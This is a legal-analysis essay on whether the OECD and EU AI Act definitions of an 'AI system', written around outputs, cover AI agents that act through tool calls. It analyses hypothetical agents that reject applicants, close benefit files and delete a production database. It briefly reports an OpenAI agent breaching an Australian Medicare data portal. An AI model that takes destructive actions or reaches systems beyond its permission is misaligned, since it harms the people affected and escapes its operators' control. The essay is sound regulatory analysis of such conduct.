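# Do legal definitions of AI written around outputs cover agents that act?

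## What does an AI agent do, and what does a legal definition of AI decide?

Laws on artificial intelligence usually begin by defining an "AI system", and they don't apply to products that fall outside the definition. Many define AI by what it generates. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024, covers machine-based systems that infer how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition other lawmakers have borrowed, uses nearly the same words. This wording fits a program that scores a loan application or drafts a letter and leaves any further action to a person.

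An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses software tools to act, with limited human approval of each step. It can send a letter, change a customer's record, run code or move money. Whether such actions count as outputs is open to dispute, so it is also unclear whether laws written around outputs cover them. The question is already a practical one. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an agent of the AI company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government learned of it only in September. ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

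### The agent cycle

Descriptions of agents differ in detail but agree that agents act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with little human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents that "perceive and act on their environment", and there "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents. The distinction between one agent and several matters little here, since several agents can act through the same means as one.

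According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of agents are built around a large language model that calls tools. A language model alone generates only text. To make it an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software, called the runtime, and supplies a written list of tools that gives each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. Almost anything one program can request from another can be a tool. The examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* include looking up the weather, reading a user's account details and refunding a lost order.

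A run then goes as follows.

1. A person, or another program, gives the model a goal together with the list of tools.
2. The model generates a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in the details.
3. The runtime reads the call and carries it out.
4. The environment changes: an email leaves, a record has a new value, a file is gone. (A mere lookup changes nothing.)
5. The runtime returns the result to the model as new input.
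6. The model generates another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or it generates a final answer and the run ends.

Whoever sets up an agent decides how often a person checks on it. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps without any.

Suppose that a public benefits office gives an agent a tool for closing case files. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays down for developers who use that company's models, a call to the tool would look like this:

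```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "close_case",
  "input": { "case_id": "48213", "reason": "incomplete file" }
}
```

When the text ends at the last brace, case 48213 is still open and the claimant's payments continue. The runtime then passes the case number to the office's records software, which marks the file as closed. If the connection fails or a runtime rule blocks the call, the text exists but the case stays open. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. The same page adds that the model can describe actions involving emails and records, but only a tool can perform them.

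For the model, the output is the text, and other software closes the case. That division is much less certain for the AI system, which is what most of these laws regulate. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent is a system and not a model, and that an agent built on another company's model gives EU law two separate things to regulate. If the runtime is part of the system, the step from text to effect happens inside what the law regulates, and the system as a whole has closed the case. In Anthropic's arrangement, the developer's own software carries out most tool calls, but Anthropic's servers carry out a few, including web search and code execution. The company behind the model may therefore also be the company behind the software that acts, or they may be two different companies.

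Engineering vocabulary doesn't help a lawyer decide whether an agent's action counts as an output. In OpenAI's interface, the tool call arrives in a field named "output", and "tool call output" means what the tool sends back afterwards. Neither use of the word covers the closing of the case, which is the only part the claimant would notice.

### Three cases

The hiring agent works for an employer that receives more applications than its staff can read. The agent compares applications with the job description, ranks the applicants, rejects those at the bottom by email and books interviews with those at the top. Real agents do similar work. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among the most common uses of agents, and the actions they record for it include screening CVs, ranking candidates, drafting rejection emails and scheduling interviews through a calendar.

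In this hypothetical, a public office tells the benefits agent to clear a backlog. The agent searches the records for files with a missing document and closes them, which ends the payments attached to them. It does not score claimants, predict anything about them or recommend anything to a caseworker. A supervisor who opened the log would find a long list of calls like the one above and a final message that the backlog has shrunk.

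The maintenance agent, also hypothetical, belongs to an online retailer whose engineers tell it to free disk space on a server. It lists the largest files, treats one as an old copy and deletes it. The file was the production database, the live record of every customer and order. The deletion may harm many people, although the agent was dealing only with files.

The three agents fit the four words in the EU definition to different degrees. A ranking of applicants is a prediction or a recommendation on almost any reading, so the hiring agent is an AI system whether or not its emails count as outputs. For the benefits agent, "decisions" fits best, though the decision is inside a tool call. Even that word seems forced for the maintenance agent, although it does choose which file to delete. All three agents also generate text, if only a final message to the person in charge, and text is "content".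 An agent could meet the definition that way, but this wouldn't show that it is covered for what it does to files and payments.

### Threshold definitions and duty triggers

A threshold definition determines whether a law or policy applies to a system at all. A duty trigger is a further test that a covered system, or a particular use of it, must meet before a given obligation applies. People who ask whether a law "covers agents" often treat these as one question, but an agent can meet the threshold definition without meeting the trigger for a given obligation.

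Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems in its "high-risk" category. A system can fall into that category in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already regulate. Or its intended use can fall in one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as education or the administration of justice.

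Recruitment is on the annex's list, so Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents as high-risk, with the full set of duties. A retailer's maintenance agent doesn't obviously fit either route. It meets the threshold, so the law applies to it, but it probably doesn't meet the trigger, so the law imposes few duties on it. The benefits agent is harder to classify because the trigger depends on intended use, and its operators meant it to clear a backlog. It is unclear whether that amounts to assessing anyone's claim, and a more careful definition of "output" wouldn't settle the matter, because the question is about the trigger.

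Other laws use a different trigger, such as whether a system makes or shapes an important decision about a person, but the structure is the same. If the maintenance agent was already an AI system, adding "actions" to the threshold definition would change nothing for its owner, because the amendment would not create the missing duty. If an agent falls outside the definition, the later triggers never apply, however serious the harm it causes.

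An agent that falls outside an AI statute would still be subject to any other law that applies to its owner. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to a different kind of statute in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010). Victims of persecution in Somalia sued a former prime minister of that country, who claimed immunity under a statute that protects any "foreign state" from suit, with listed exceptions. The Court held that an individual official does not meet the statute's definition of a "foreign state", so the older common law governed his claim instead. For agents in Europe, Nannini and colleagues count data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law among the rules that can apply alongside the AI Act. They advise providers to start from an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and to worry less about how to classify its architecture.

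### Lists, and two rules for reading them

The discussion so far has taken the list in the definition at face value, but lawyers first ask whether the list is illustrative or closed. An illustrative list gives examples, usually after "such as" or "including", and normally leaves room for items it doesn't name, while a closed list covers only the items it names. The immunity statute in *Samantar* uses both kinds of drafting. Under the statute, a foreign state "includes" its political subdivisions and agencies, and the Court accepted that "include" can introduce examples. An agency, however, "means any entity" with three stated characteristics, so an entity that lacks one of them is not an agency.

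The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing on the presumptions US judges use when they read statutes, describes *expressio unius*, the principle that mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others. Under this principle, if a law limited outputs to a closed list of predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, a deleted database would count as an output only if it fit one of those four terms.

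"Such as" removes that difficulty but does not settle whether agents are covered, because examples leave a list open only to more things of the same sort. Judges call this reading a word by the company it keeps (*noscitur a sociis*). In *Samantar*, the former prime minister argued that the list was illustrative and so had room for officials. The Court was willing to suppose that it was illustrative but still ruled against him, because everything on the list was an entity and an official is a human being.

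Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions can be described in two ways. The first is as information, which changes nothing until a person or another machine acts on it. Deleting a database seems not to belong in that group. The second is as anything a system works out from its input and sends into the world with some effect, which would include the deletion. Both descriptions fit the four words, and this is a known weakness of the rule that words in a list should be read in light of each other. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025), a study of how US courts use the rule, notes that it is difficult to find a common theme and support it from the context. It also reports that some scholars think judges can use the rule to bring in their own policy preferences. "Decisions" is the hardest of the four words to treat as only information. When an agent decides to close a file and no human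 stands between the decision and the closing, it is hard to separate the information from the action.

The other rule, which lawyers call the rule against surplusage, is that every word in a statute should add to its meaning. The Supreme Court applied both rules to one list in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute gives the president emergency powers over foreign trade using nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and the government argued that the power to "regulate" imports included a power to put tariffs on them. The Court disagreed because if "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent supposed, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". It also noted that none of those verbs was about raising revenue, and that when Congress wants to address both regulating and taxing, it names them separately.

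The rule against surplusage can be used to argue both for and against covering agents. Some texts name actions alongside outputs. If "outputs" already included actions, the extra word would be redundant, so a text with "outputs" alone presumably covers less. *Samantar* contains the same kind of argument. Another part of the immunity statute mentions the acts of a foreign state "or of any official or employee", which would be redundant if "foreign state" already included officials. But "decisions" must also add something to "recommendations", and the natural reading is that it adds outcomes that take effect without a person adopting them, as when an agent closes a file.

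Such arguments are weaker than their confident tone suggests. The Congressional Research Service describes the canons as presumptions that text and context can rebut, and notes that the Supreme Court has acknowledged that redundancy is common in drafting. A legislature may write "outputs or actions" out of caution, without thinking that "outputs" alone would be narrower. The Court also said in 2024 that a statute's meaning is fixed when the legislature enacts it. An old word can still apply to a new machine, so a definition may cover agents that arrived after its enactment. But today's engineering usage, such as the name of a field in OpenAI's interface, is weak evidence of what a legislature meant some years ago.

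The two rules are also American rules for interpreting American statutes. The OECD's definition is not a statute, and European judges interpret the AI Act by their own methods. Outside the United States, the two rules are persuasive only as common sense about how people use lists.

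## Does the OECD definition treat an action as an output?

The OECD has adopted two versions of its definition of an AI system, and neither contains the word "action". Many other definitions copy its list of outputs. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most definitions in regulation and technical standards derive from the OECD's.

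### The texts of 2019 and 2023

The first version of the definition appeared in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles for governments and for organisations that build or use AI. The OECD Council replaced the definition in November 2023, and the current text keeps the 2023 wording.

| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
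| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| What comes out | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
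| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The 2019 definition doesn't use the word "output", and it limits what a system can make to three things. In a longer version from the same year, which the OECD (2021) still included in its slides two years later, a system influences its environment "by producing an output (recommendations, predictions or decisions)". The words in brackets appear to define "output", so the longer version was no wider.

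The 2023 text makes "outputs" the general category and uses "such as" to turn the list into examples. This is the most important edit for agents, and the OECD gives no reason for it. The current Recommendation lists five aims of the 2023 changes, including covering generative AI and recognising that objectives can be implicit, but none of them concerns the words "such as".

The OECD did explain the addition of "content". In *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* (2023), the OECD describes content as technically a subset of "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The new word only made it clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. If a video can count as a prediction or a decision, the OECD reads those words very broadly, and a tool call should have no trouble fitting, since a language model generates it in the same way as any other text. The remark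 also weakens arguments from redundancy. The OECD knowingly added a word that, on its own view, added no scope, so the absence of "actions" can't prove that actions lie outside the list. (It could have added "actions" for clarity too, and didn't.)

An agent gets its overall goal from a person but works out smaller goals on the way. Nobody told the maintenance agent to delete that particular file, for example. Under the 2019 text, someone could have argued that an agent pursuing goals of its own making no longer had "human-defined" objectives. The revised wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", removes that argument. The OECD's later post *What is AI?* adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems, as an agent does when it delegates work to another agent, though the development of the system still traces back to a human.

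The position of "can" also changed. The 2019 definition referred to a system that "can" make decisions "influencing" an environment. The 2023 definition refers to outputs that "can" influence an environment, so an output qualifies if it is capable of having an effect, even if no effect follows.

### How "action" became "output"

Sun and colleagues trace the OECD's wording to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook describes AI in terms of agents, which perceive an environment and act in it. Each agent has an "agent function", which "maps any given percept sequence to an action". The function determines what the agent does next from everything it has perceived so far.

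The OECD's experts adapted the textbook's model of an agent in 2018. In the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, an AI system has three elements. Sensors collect data from the environment. "Operational logic" interprets the data and provides an output of recommendations, predictions or decisions. Actuators then change the environment based on that output. Sun and colleagues consider operational logic almost identical to the textbook's agent function, but the agent function produces an action, while operational logic produces only the output that the actuators act on.

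```
Textbook:   everything perceived so far  ->  action
OECD:       sensor data  ->  output  ->  actuator  ->  changed environment
AI agent:   goal and results so far  ->  tool call  ->  runtime  ->  deleted file
```

In the OECD's version, deleting a file is something an actuator does with an output, not an output itself. But the actuator is one of the system's three elements, so the system still acts. The OECD page also doesn't separate outputs from actions consistently, because it lists "accelerating, braking, etc." among a self-driving car's decisions.

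The OECD's stated reasons for the 2023 edits don't explain why "actions" was never added to the list of outputs, so any explanation has to come from the history of the framework. The diagram originally showed acting separately, so there was no need to repeat it in the list. The experts also wanted to include systems whose actuators are people. For example, a credit-scoring program produces a score, and a bank employee then grants or refuses the loan. The program takes no action itself, but it produces an output, as a self-driving car does.

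The OECD later removed the separate place for acting. According to Sun and colleagues, it combined "Outcomes" and "Acting" in 2022 to simplify its framework for classifying AI systems, and in the diagram it published in 2024, "influence" replaces "acting". The OECD did not add "acting" to the definition's list of outputs. However, the OECD (2022) slides on the classification framework group action with output, placing "System action (autonomy level)" under the heading "Task & Output".

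The explanations also kept the textbook's language. The 2023 post on the new definition, which one republication credits to Russell, explains that "physical" replaced "real" as the description of environments because virtual environments are also real, in that they "accept real actions from the AI system". This point is useful when applying the definition to agents, which mostly act on databases, mailboxes and accounts.

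The omission of actions therefore looks more like something carried over from a diagram than a choice to exclude systems that act. That weakens the argument that actions aren't outputs because the list doesn't mention them, but it doesn't show that anyone meant the list to cover an action such as deleting a file.

### The explanatory memorandum of 2024

The OECD came closest to a direct answer in March 2024. Its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024) ranks kinds of output by their autonomy, from predictions at the bottom to decisions at the top. A "decision" includes cases where the AI system affects its environment directly.

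The memorandum's example is a driver-assistance system. The system might predict that something in front of the car is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to brake and apply the brake.

A car could produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision from the same camera image, but each leaves the driver a different amount to do. After a prediction, the driver has to work out the right response and carry it out. After a recommendation, the driver only has to carry it out. After a decision, the car is already slowing down. "Decision" here covers both choosing to brake and braking.

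The maintenance agent could work at any of the same three levels. It could report that a file looks like an old copy, suggest that an engineer delete it, or delete it. If applying a brake is a decision, and a decision is an output, then deleting a file seems to be an output too.

Other passages in the memorandum support this reading. One, which Sun and colleagues quote, describes an AI system that uses a model of its environment "to select actions by examining their possible consequences". Another concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. Such a system may rely on a "policy", a rule that picks an action for each situation. The memorandum classes a policy as an AI model in the general sense of an "input-output function", and a policy's output is a choice of action. The OECD's summary of the memorandum describes autonomy as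 the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement".

The remarks about models and policies show only that an output can be a choice of action, since selecting an action is different from performing it. The braking example is stronger evidence, but it concerns a car, where the link between software and brake is short and belongs to one product, whereas an agent may act through software that several companies own. Sun and colleagues also find that the memorandum describes an "AI model" in several conflicting ways, which is a reason not to rely too much on its exact wording.

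### The case for coverage

The argument that the definition covers what agents do has four premises.

1. A tool call is an output, because the system generates it from its input.
2. When a system acts on its environment with no person in between, the action is a decision.
3. The words after "such as" are examples, so an output need not match any of them exactly.
4. An output need only be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

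The modest conclusion one might draw from these premises is that an agent is an AI system. This follows if the agent generates tool calls and a tool call can influence an environment. The more ambitious conclusion is that the action itself, closing the case or losing the file, is an output. This needs the premise about decisions, which is the subject of most of the disagreement.

Critics can read the four listed words as kinds of information and conclude that nothing else is an output. The tool call would still count, since it is text. The deletion is harder to classify as an output, and the rest of the Recommendation partly supports the critics. Its transparency principle calls for information on what "led to the prediction, content, recommendation or decision", so that people whom a system affects can "understand the output". That passage doesn't include "such as", so the four words seem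 to cover every kind of output. If they do, a deletion is an output only if it is a decision. It could still count as one because, according to the memorandum, "decision" includes direct effects on the environment.

The OECD defines an AI system rather than a model, so its definition can cover deleting a file even if, as an engineer might object, the runtime carries out the deletion. Sun and colleagues conclude from the OECD's own examples that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model". The memorandum, for instance, attributes braking to the driver-assistance system, although the software does not itself press on the wheels.

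This reply can make the AI system too broad. If everything that carries out an output is part of the system, then so is the bank employee who refuses the loan, since the OECD allows actuators to be people. Sun and colleagues list this among the ambiguities of the 2019 framework. A workable boundary would include a runtime that the agent's developer supplies and that carries out calls automatically, but exclude the employee, who can refuse to carry out an output. A bank's payment service is harder to classify, because the agent sends an instruction and another company's software moves the money. Even so, no person intervenes between the instruction and the payment, and the memorandum's ranking depends on how much is left to a person.

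The engineering objection also has an awkward consequence for the people who make it. If the runtime is outside the AI system, the tool call crosses the system's boundary and is plainly its output. If the runtime is inside, the tool call only passes between parts of the system, and the first thing to reach the environment is the change to the file. Someone who denies that such a change is an output has to say that when a system deletes a database, its only output is the message reporting success, which would make "output" a poor guide to what the system does.

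The best objection to treating an action as an output is grammatical. The definition refers to outputs "that can influence" environments, which separates an output from its influence. The deletion is a change in the environment, so it is the influence rather than the output. This reading is hard to fault, and it matches the older diagram, which places the actuator after the output. The modest conclusion still holds, because the definition requires only an output that can influence an environment, and a tool call is one even if the runtime blocks it.

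The grammar is a strong objection to the ambitious conclusion, and the reply depends on the memorandum, which counts some effects as part of a "decision". That reply needs a limit, or every later consequence would also be an output, including the orders that the retailer can't ship and the customers who leave. The memorandum's test of direct effect sets that limit by including the deletion, which is the direct effect of the call, and excluding the lost customers.

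The modest conclusion is almost certain under the 2023 text. The ambitious conclusion is the better reading if the memorandum counts, and about as plausible as the alternative if only the sentence itself counts.

### The maintenance agent on both readings

On the narrow reading, the maintenance agent's outputs are all text: the calls that list the largest files, the call that deletes one of them, and the closing message about free disk space. The loss of the production database is the influence those outputs had on the environment. On the wide reading, the deletion is also an output, because it is a decision that took effect directly. The agent is an AI system on either reading, and the choice between them matters only where one of the Recommendation's principles uses the word "output".

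Under the OECD's accountability principle, organisations that deploy or operate AI should ensure traceability, including for decisions, "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs". On the narrow reading, where the output is only the text the agent produces, the retailer might satisfy this with a log of tool calls. The log would show that the agent deleted a file with a certain name, and possibly that it took the file for an old copy. It needn't show that the file was the production database, since that is a fact about the server. On the wide reading, where the output includes what the deletion did, the retailer would have to be able to reconstruct those effects, so it would need records of the server's state as well as the agent's text.

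The transparency principle also calls for information that lets people harmed by a system "challenge its output". A customer whose order history has vanished wants to dispute the deletion, and a right to dispute a line of structured text is of little use to them. The narrow reading could still let them dispute the deletion if a challenge to the call counted as a challenge to whatever it caused, but the principle doesn't spell out that extra step.

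Other principles avoid the problem because they don't mention outputs. Under the safety principle, people should have mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that risks "undue harm" or exhibits "undesired behaviour". Deleting a production database is undesired behaviour however "output" is read. The OECD added this language in 2024, when it revised the principles but not the definition.

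### The OECD's 2026 paper on agents

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, collects existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, identifies the features they cite most often, and maps those features to the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, reports that the comparison drew on 18 sources.

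| Element of the OECD definition | How often definitions of AI agents include it |
|---|---|
| Objectives | All 18 sources |
| Outputs | All 18 sources, with outputs "typically in the form of actions" |
| Autonomy | Most definitions |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently, but not universally |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently, but not universally |
| Inference | Frequently, though often only by implication |
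| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

The figure of 18 out of 18 is for outputs. PPC Land gives no separate number for the sources that describe those outputs as actions, only the word "typically".

The entry for outputs is still the closest the OECD has come to an explicit answer. Part of the result follows from the method. The paper uses the elements of the AI system definition as its categories, which presupposes that agents are AI systems, and everything an agent does has to go into one of them. But the paper also had a category for "influence on the environment", where actions belong according to the grammatical objection, and it put them under outputs instead.

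The paper is modest evidence about ordinary usage because 18 definitions is a small sample. Their writers were also describing agents, and had no reason to care where a legal text draws the line between an output and its effects.

The paper also sets out four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act. At the second, the system proposes an action and takes it only if a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. The lowest level matches a "recommendation" in the 2024 memorandum, and the highest two match a "decision".

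An agent that waits for approval is harder to classify, because its output could be a recommendation or a decision. Suppose the hiring agent drafts forty rejection emails and sends them once a manager clicks a button. The manager has decided, so the emails look like the result of a recommendation, yet the agent's software sends them. A manager who reads every draft is like the driver who hears a warning and brakes, but one who clicks without reading has left the choice to the agent, whatever its formal level of autonomy. Under the open list of 2023, the agent is an AI system in both cases, but the classification would matter for a rule that applies only to decisions.

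Some critics think that fitting agents into the existing definition misses the larger problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, including the OECD Recommendation, and finds a "structural, recurrent" failure to address the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. This finding is compatible with the definition covering agents, since the Recommendation can apply to the maintenance agent yet give no specific guidance on whether an agent should have permission to delete files from a live server.

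### What force these documents have

None of the OECD's texts on this point is legally binding. OECD Recommendations are political commitments, which the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to implement. The Council also agreed its definition only "for the purpose of this Recommendation".

The memorandum ranks lower still, because the OECD presents its contents as "proposed clarifications" and the Council did not write the braking example into the definition. According to the OECD's summary, the definition deliberately leaves liability aside and does not "pre-determine or pre-empt" the choices of individual jurisdictions. Lawmakers who use the definition may need further criteria to narrow it for a particular context. The OECD labels the 2026 paper on agents a working paper, and the OECD post summarising it includes a disclaimer that the post's opinions are those of its authors.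 According to PPC Land, sixteen national delegations gave input on the paper. Their input gives the paper some diplomatic weight, but no one is bound to follow it when interpreting the Recommendation.

The documents can matter more in practice than their status suggests. The Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance for Australian public agencies, adopts the OECD definition word for word and tells agencies they may refer to the explanatory material on the OECD's website. An official unsure whether an AI agent "decides" when it closes a benefits file will find the driver-assistance example there.

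If a legislature copied the OECD's definition, a court interpreting the statute can treat the memorandum as evidence of what the words meant to the body that wrote them. That evidence is stronger if the memorandum was already public when the legislature acted. The 2026 paper came too late to influence most of the laws now in force. A regulator may also have published its own reading, as the European Commission has done for "decisions" in the EU AI Act. Some US texts still use the 2019 wording, which has no "such as". Under those texts, an action has to qualify as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so the meaning of "decision" matters even more than under the OECD's current definition.

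## Does the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system include agents?

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system almost certainly includes agents built around a language model. Article 3(1) uses nearly the same words as the OECD's 2023 definition, so the argument that a tool call is an output applies here too. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also written that the Act's definitions cover agents, although the reasons it gives don't fully support that conclusion.

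### The seven elements

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The maintenance agent, which deleted a retailer's production database while freeing disk space, meets them as follows.

| Element | Words of Article 3(1) | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Software that runs on a server |
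| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Picks and deletes files without asking anyone |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional, so the agent needn't learn anything |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Free disk space |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | A trained language model turns a list of files into tool calls |
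| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Tool calls, the choice of a file, a closing message |
| Influence | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | The calls can change what is on the server |

Nannini and colleagues conclude that an AI agent "satisfies every element of this definition", and argue this for autonomy, adaptiveness and influence. They are plainly right about autonomy. The phrase "varying levels" covers an agent that needs confirmation for each action as well as one that needs none. The threshold is also low. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, the introductory passage of the Act that explains the definition, a system needs only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". For the European Commission, even a program that produces a recommendation by itself after a person has typed in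 the data is autonomous enough.

Their argument about adaptiveness is more doubtful. They count an agent as adaptive when it uses what it read earlier in a run, draws on stored memories or adjusts to feedback. Recital 12 ties adaptiveness to "self-learning capabilities", and an agent that reads a list of files and then picks one hasn't obviously learned anything in that sense. But under the definition a system "may" adapt and doesn't have to, so agents wouldn't be excluded even if this argument is wrong.

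The part of the definition about objectives is slightly awkward too. The European Commission describes explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes in the system, and implicit ones as goals that an observer can deduce from its behaviour or assumptions. The engineers' instruction to free disk space is clearly stated, but they typed it in during use, so no developer encoded it. It's hard to imagine a company escaping the Act on this ground, because training a model to follow instructions also gives it an explicit or implicit objective.

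The clause on influence, Nannini and colleagues argue, captures what separates agents from models that "merely produce text". That overstates it, since outputs only need to be able to influence an environment, and a chatbot's text can do that. The useful part of their argument is that they put an agent's changes to files and records under influence and not under outputs. They can therefore show that an agent is an AI system without claiming that a deletion is itself an output. Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2025), in *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act*, a short paper from a European federation of data protection officers, do the same. Their example of influence on a physical environment is an agent that books airline tickets. (The booking first changes a reservations database, which is a virtual environment if anything is, but either kind will do.)

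### From taking actions to generating outputs

EU texts used to define AI by what it does. In a 2018 communication, the Commission described AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. A year later, the Commission's expert group on AI described systems that act in the physical or digital dimension and decide on the best action towards a given goal. The maintenance agent clearly fits both descriptions.

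The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dropped this language. It covered software that was developed with techniques listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The final Act kept the reference to outputs, but it replaced the list of techniques with a requirement of inference, added autonomy, and no longer required humans to define the objectives.

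This history gives a company only a weak argument that its agent falls outside the Act. The company could say that EU institutions had a definition with "actions" available and adopted one without it, but the 2018 and 2019 texts were descriptions in policy papers, never drafts of the Act. Recital 12 also gives a different reason for the wording, which is close alignment with the work of international organisations. The borrowing may have gone both ways, since the EU proposal already had "such as" and "content" more than two years before the OECD adopted them.

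The word "actions" remains in the recital's explanation of autonomy, quoted above, but it supports the case for coverage less than it seems to. The Commission thinks a program that produces a recommendation unaided already shows independence of action. If so, generating an output is one way of acting, but it doesn't follow that every action is an output.

### How the Commission reads "outputs"

The European Commission's guidelines discuss each of the four listed outputs, and the passage on recommendations matters most for agents. Its example is a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate. The Commission adds that if recommendations "are automatically applied, they become decisions". The hiring agent's ranking is a recommendation as long as a manager reads it, and becomes a decision once the agent sends the rejections itself.

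The Commission defines decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system". It says that outputting a decision implies a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the surrounding environment "without any human intervention". By this description, the benefits agent makes a decision when it closes a file, and the maintenance agent makes one when it deletes a file. The discussion of self-driving cars also fits, since it describes their software as taking "decisions to adjust their behaviour". On influence, the last element of the definition, the Commission adds that AI systems "actively impact" the environments in which they operate. It lists digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems as examples of virtual environments, and a retailer's server would be hard to exclude.

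This strongly supports treating agents as AI systems, but it gives weaker support to the more ambitious claim that the deletion is itself an output. The Commission describes the decision as the conclusion or choice, and the outcome as something the process then produces in the environment. The guidelines therefore separate the two, much as the grammar of Article 3(1) does. Yet they also make the label depend on what happens next. The same choice of candidate is a recommendation if a human evaluates it and a decision if software applies it, so you couldn't tell which it was from the text of a tool call alone.

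One weakness of the Commission's guidelines is that, read literally, they close a list that the legislature left open. The Commission writes that outputs "belong to four broad categories", but Article 3(1) introduces the four with "such as" and recital 12 with "include". This matters little for agents, because the Commission describes decisions so broadly that most of what an agent does fits that category. It would matter more for a future kind of output that fits none of the four.

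The other weakness is the claim that predictions "require the least human involvement". The OECD's 2024 memorandum, which the guidelines cite on another point, ranks predictions as the least autonomous output. The guidelines also describe decisions as involving no human at all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. Perhaps the Commission meant that software can generate a prediction without help, but the same is true of a decision. The error doesn't change the result for agents, but it is a reason not to rely on the guidelines' finer distinctions.

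### Why a deletion script stays outside

The retailer could have freed its disk space without AI, using a short script that deletes every file above a certain size that is more than ninety days old. The script could destroy the same database and cause the same loss, but the AI Act would not apply to it.

Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This covers the script, because a programmer chose the size and age it applies. The maintenance agent has no such rule and uses a model that learned from data to infer, from file names and other clues, which file looks like an old copy. The European Commission's examples of AI techniques include language models that learn to predict the next piece of text, so an agent built on one easily meets the inference element of the definition.

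What a system does to its environment therefore isn't enough to make it an AI system. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth accordingly. Although this automatically affects a physical system, the guidelines place the network outside the definition, on the ground that it only speeds up well-established optimisation methods. People who argue that acting brings agents within the definition, or takes them outside it, are focusing on the wrong element.

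The distinction between following rules and inferring is unclear in places. The Commission lists "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" among the operations by which knowledge-based AI systems reason, but it excludes a database program that sorts and filters, and a chess program that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring rule. Agents built on large language models are not borderline cases, but some products that vendors call agents may be. A customer service "agent" that follows a fixed script of menus is ordinary automation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the warning that not every "automated decision-making system" falls within the Act.

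Suppose a language model reads the amount on an invoice and a fixed rule then pays any invoice below 500 euros. A programmer wrote the payment rule, but the model infers the amount, so the workflow doesn't rest "solely" on human rules and is probably an AI system. Similar reasoning applies to the runtime around an agent's model. A company that sold only a runtime, without a model, would arguably be selling ordinary software, but the same code becomes part of an AI system when a developer connects it to a model.

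### The Service Desk's answer

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says in its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category under the Act, but that the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

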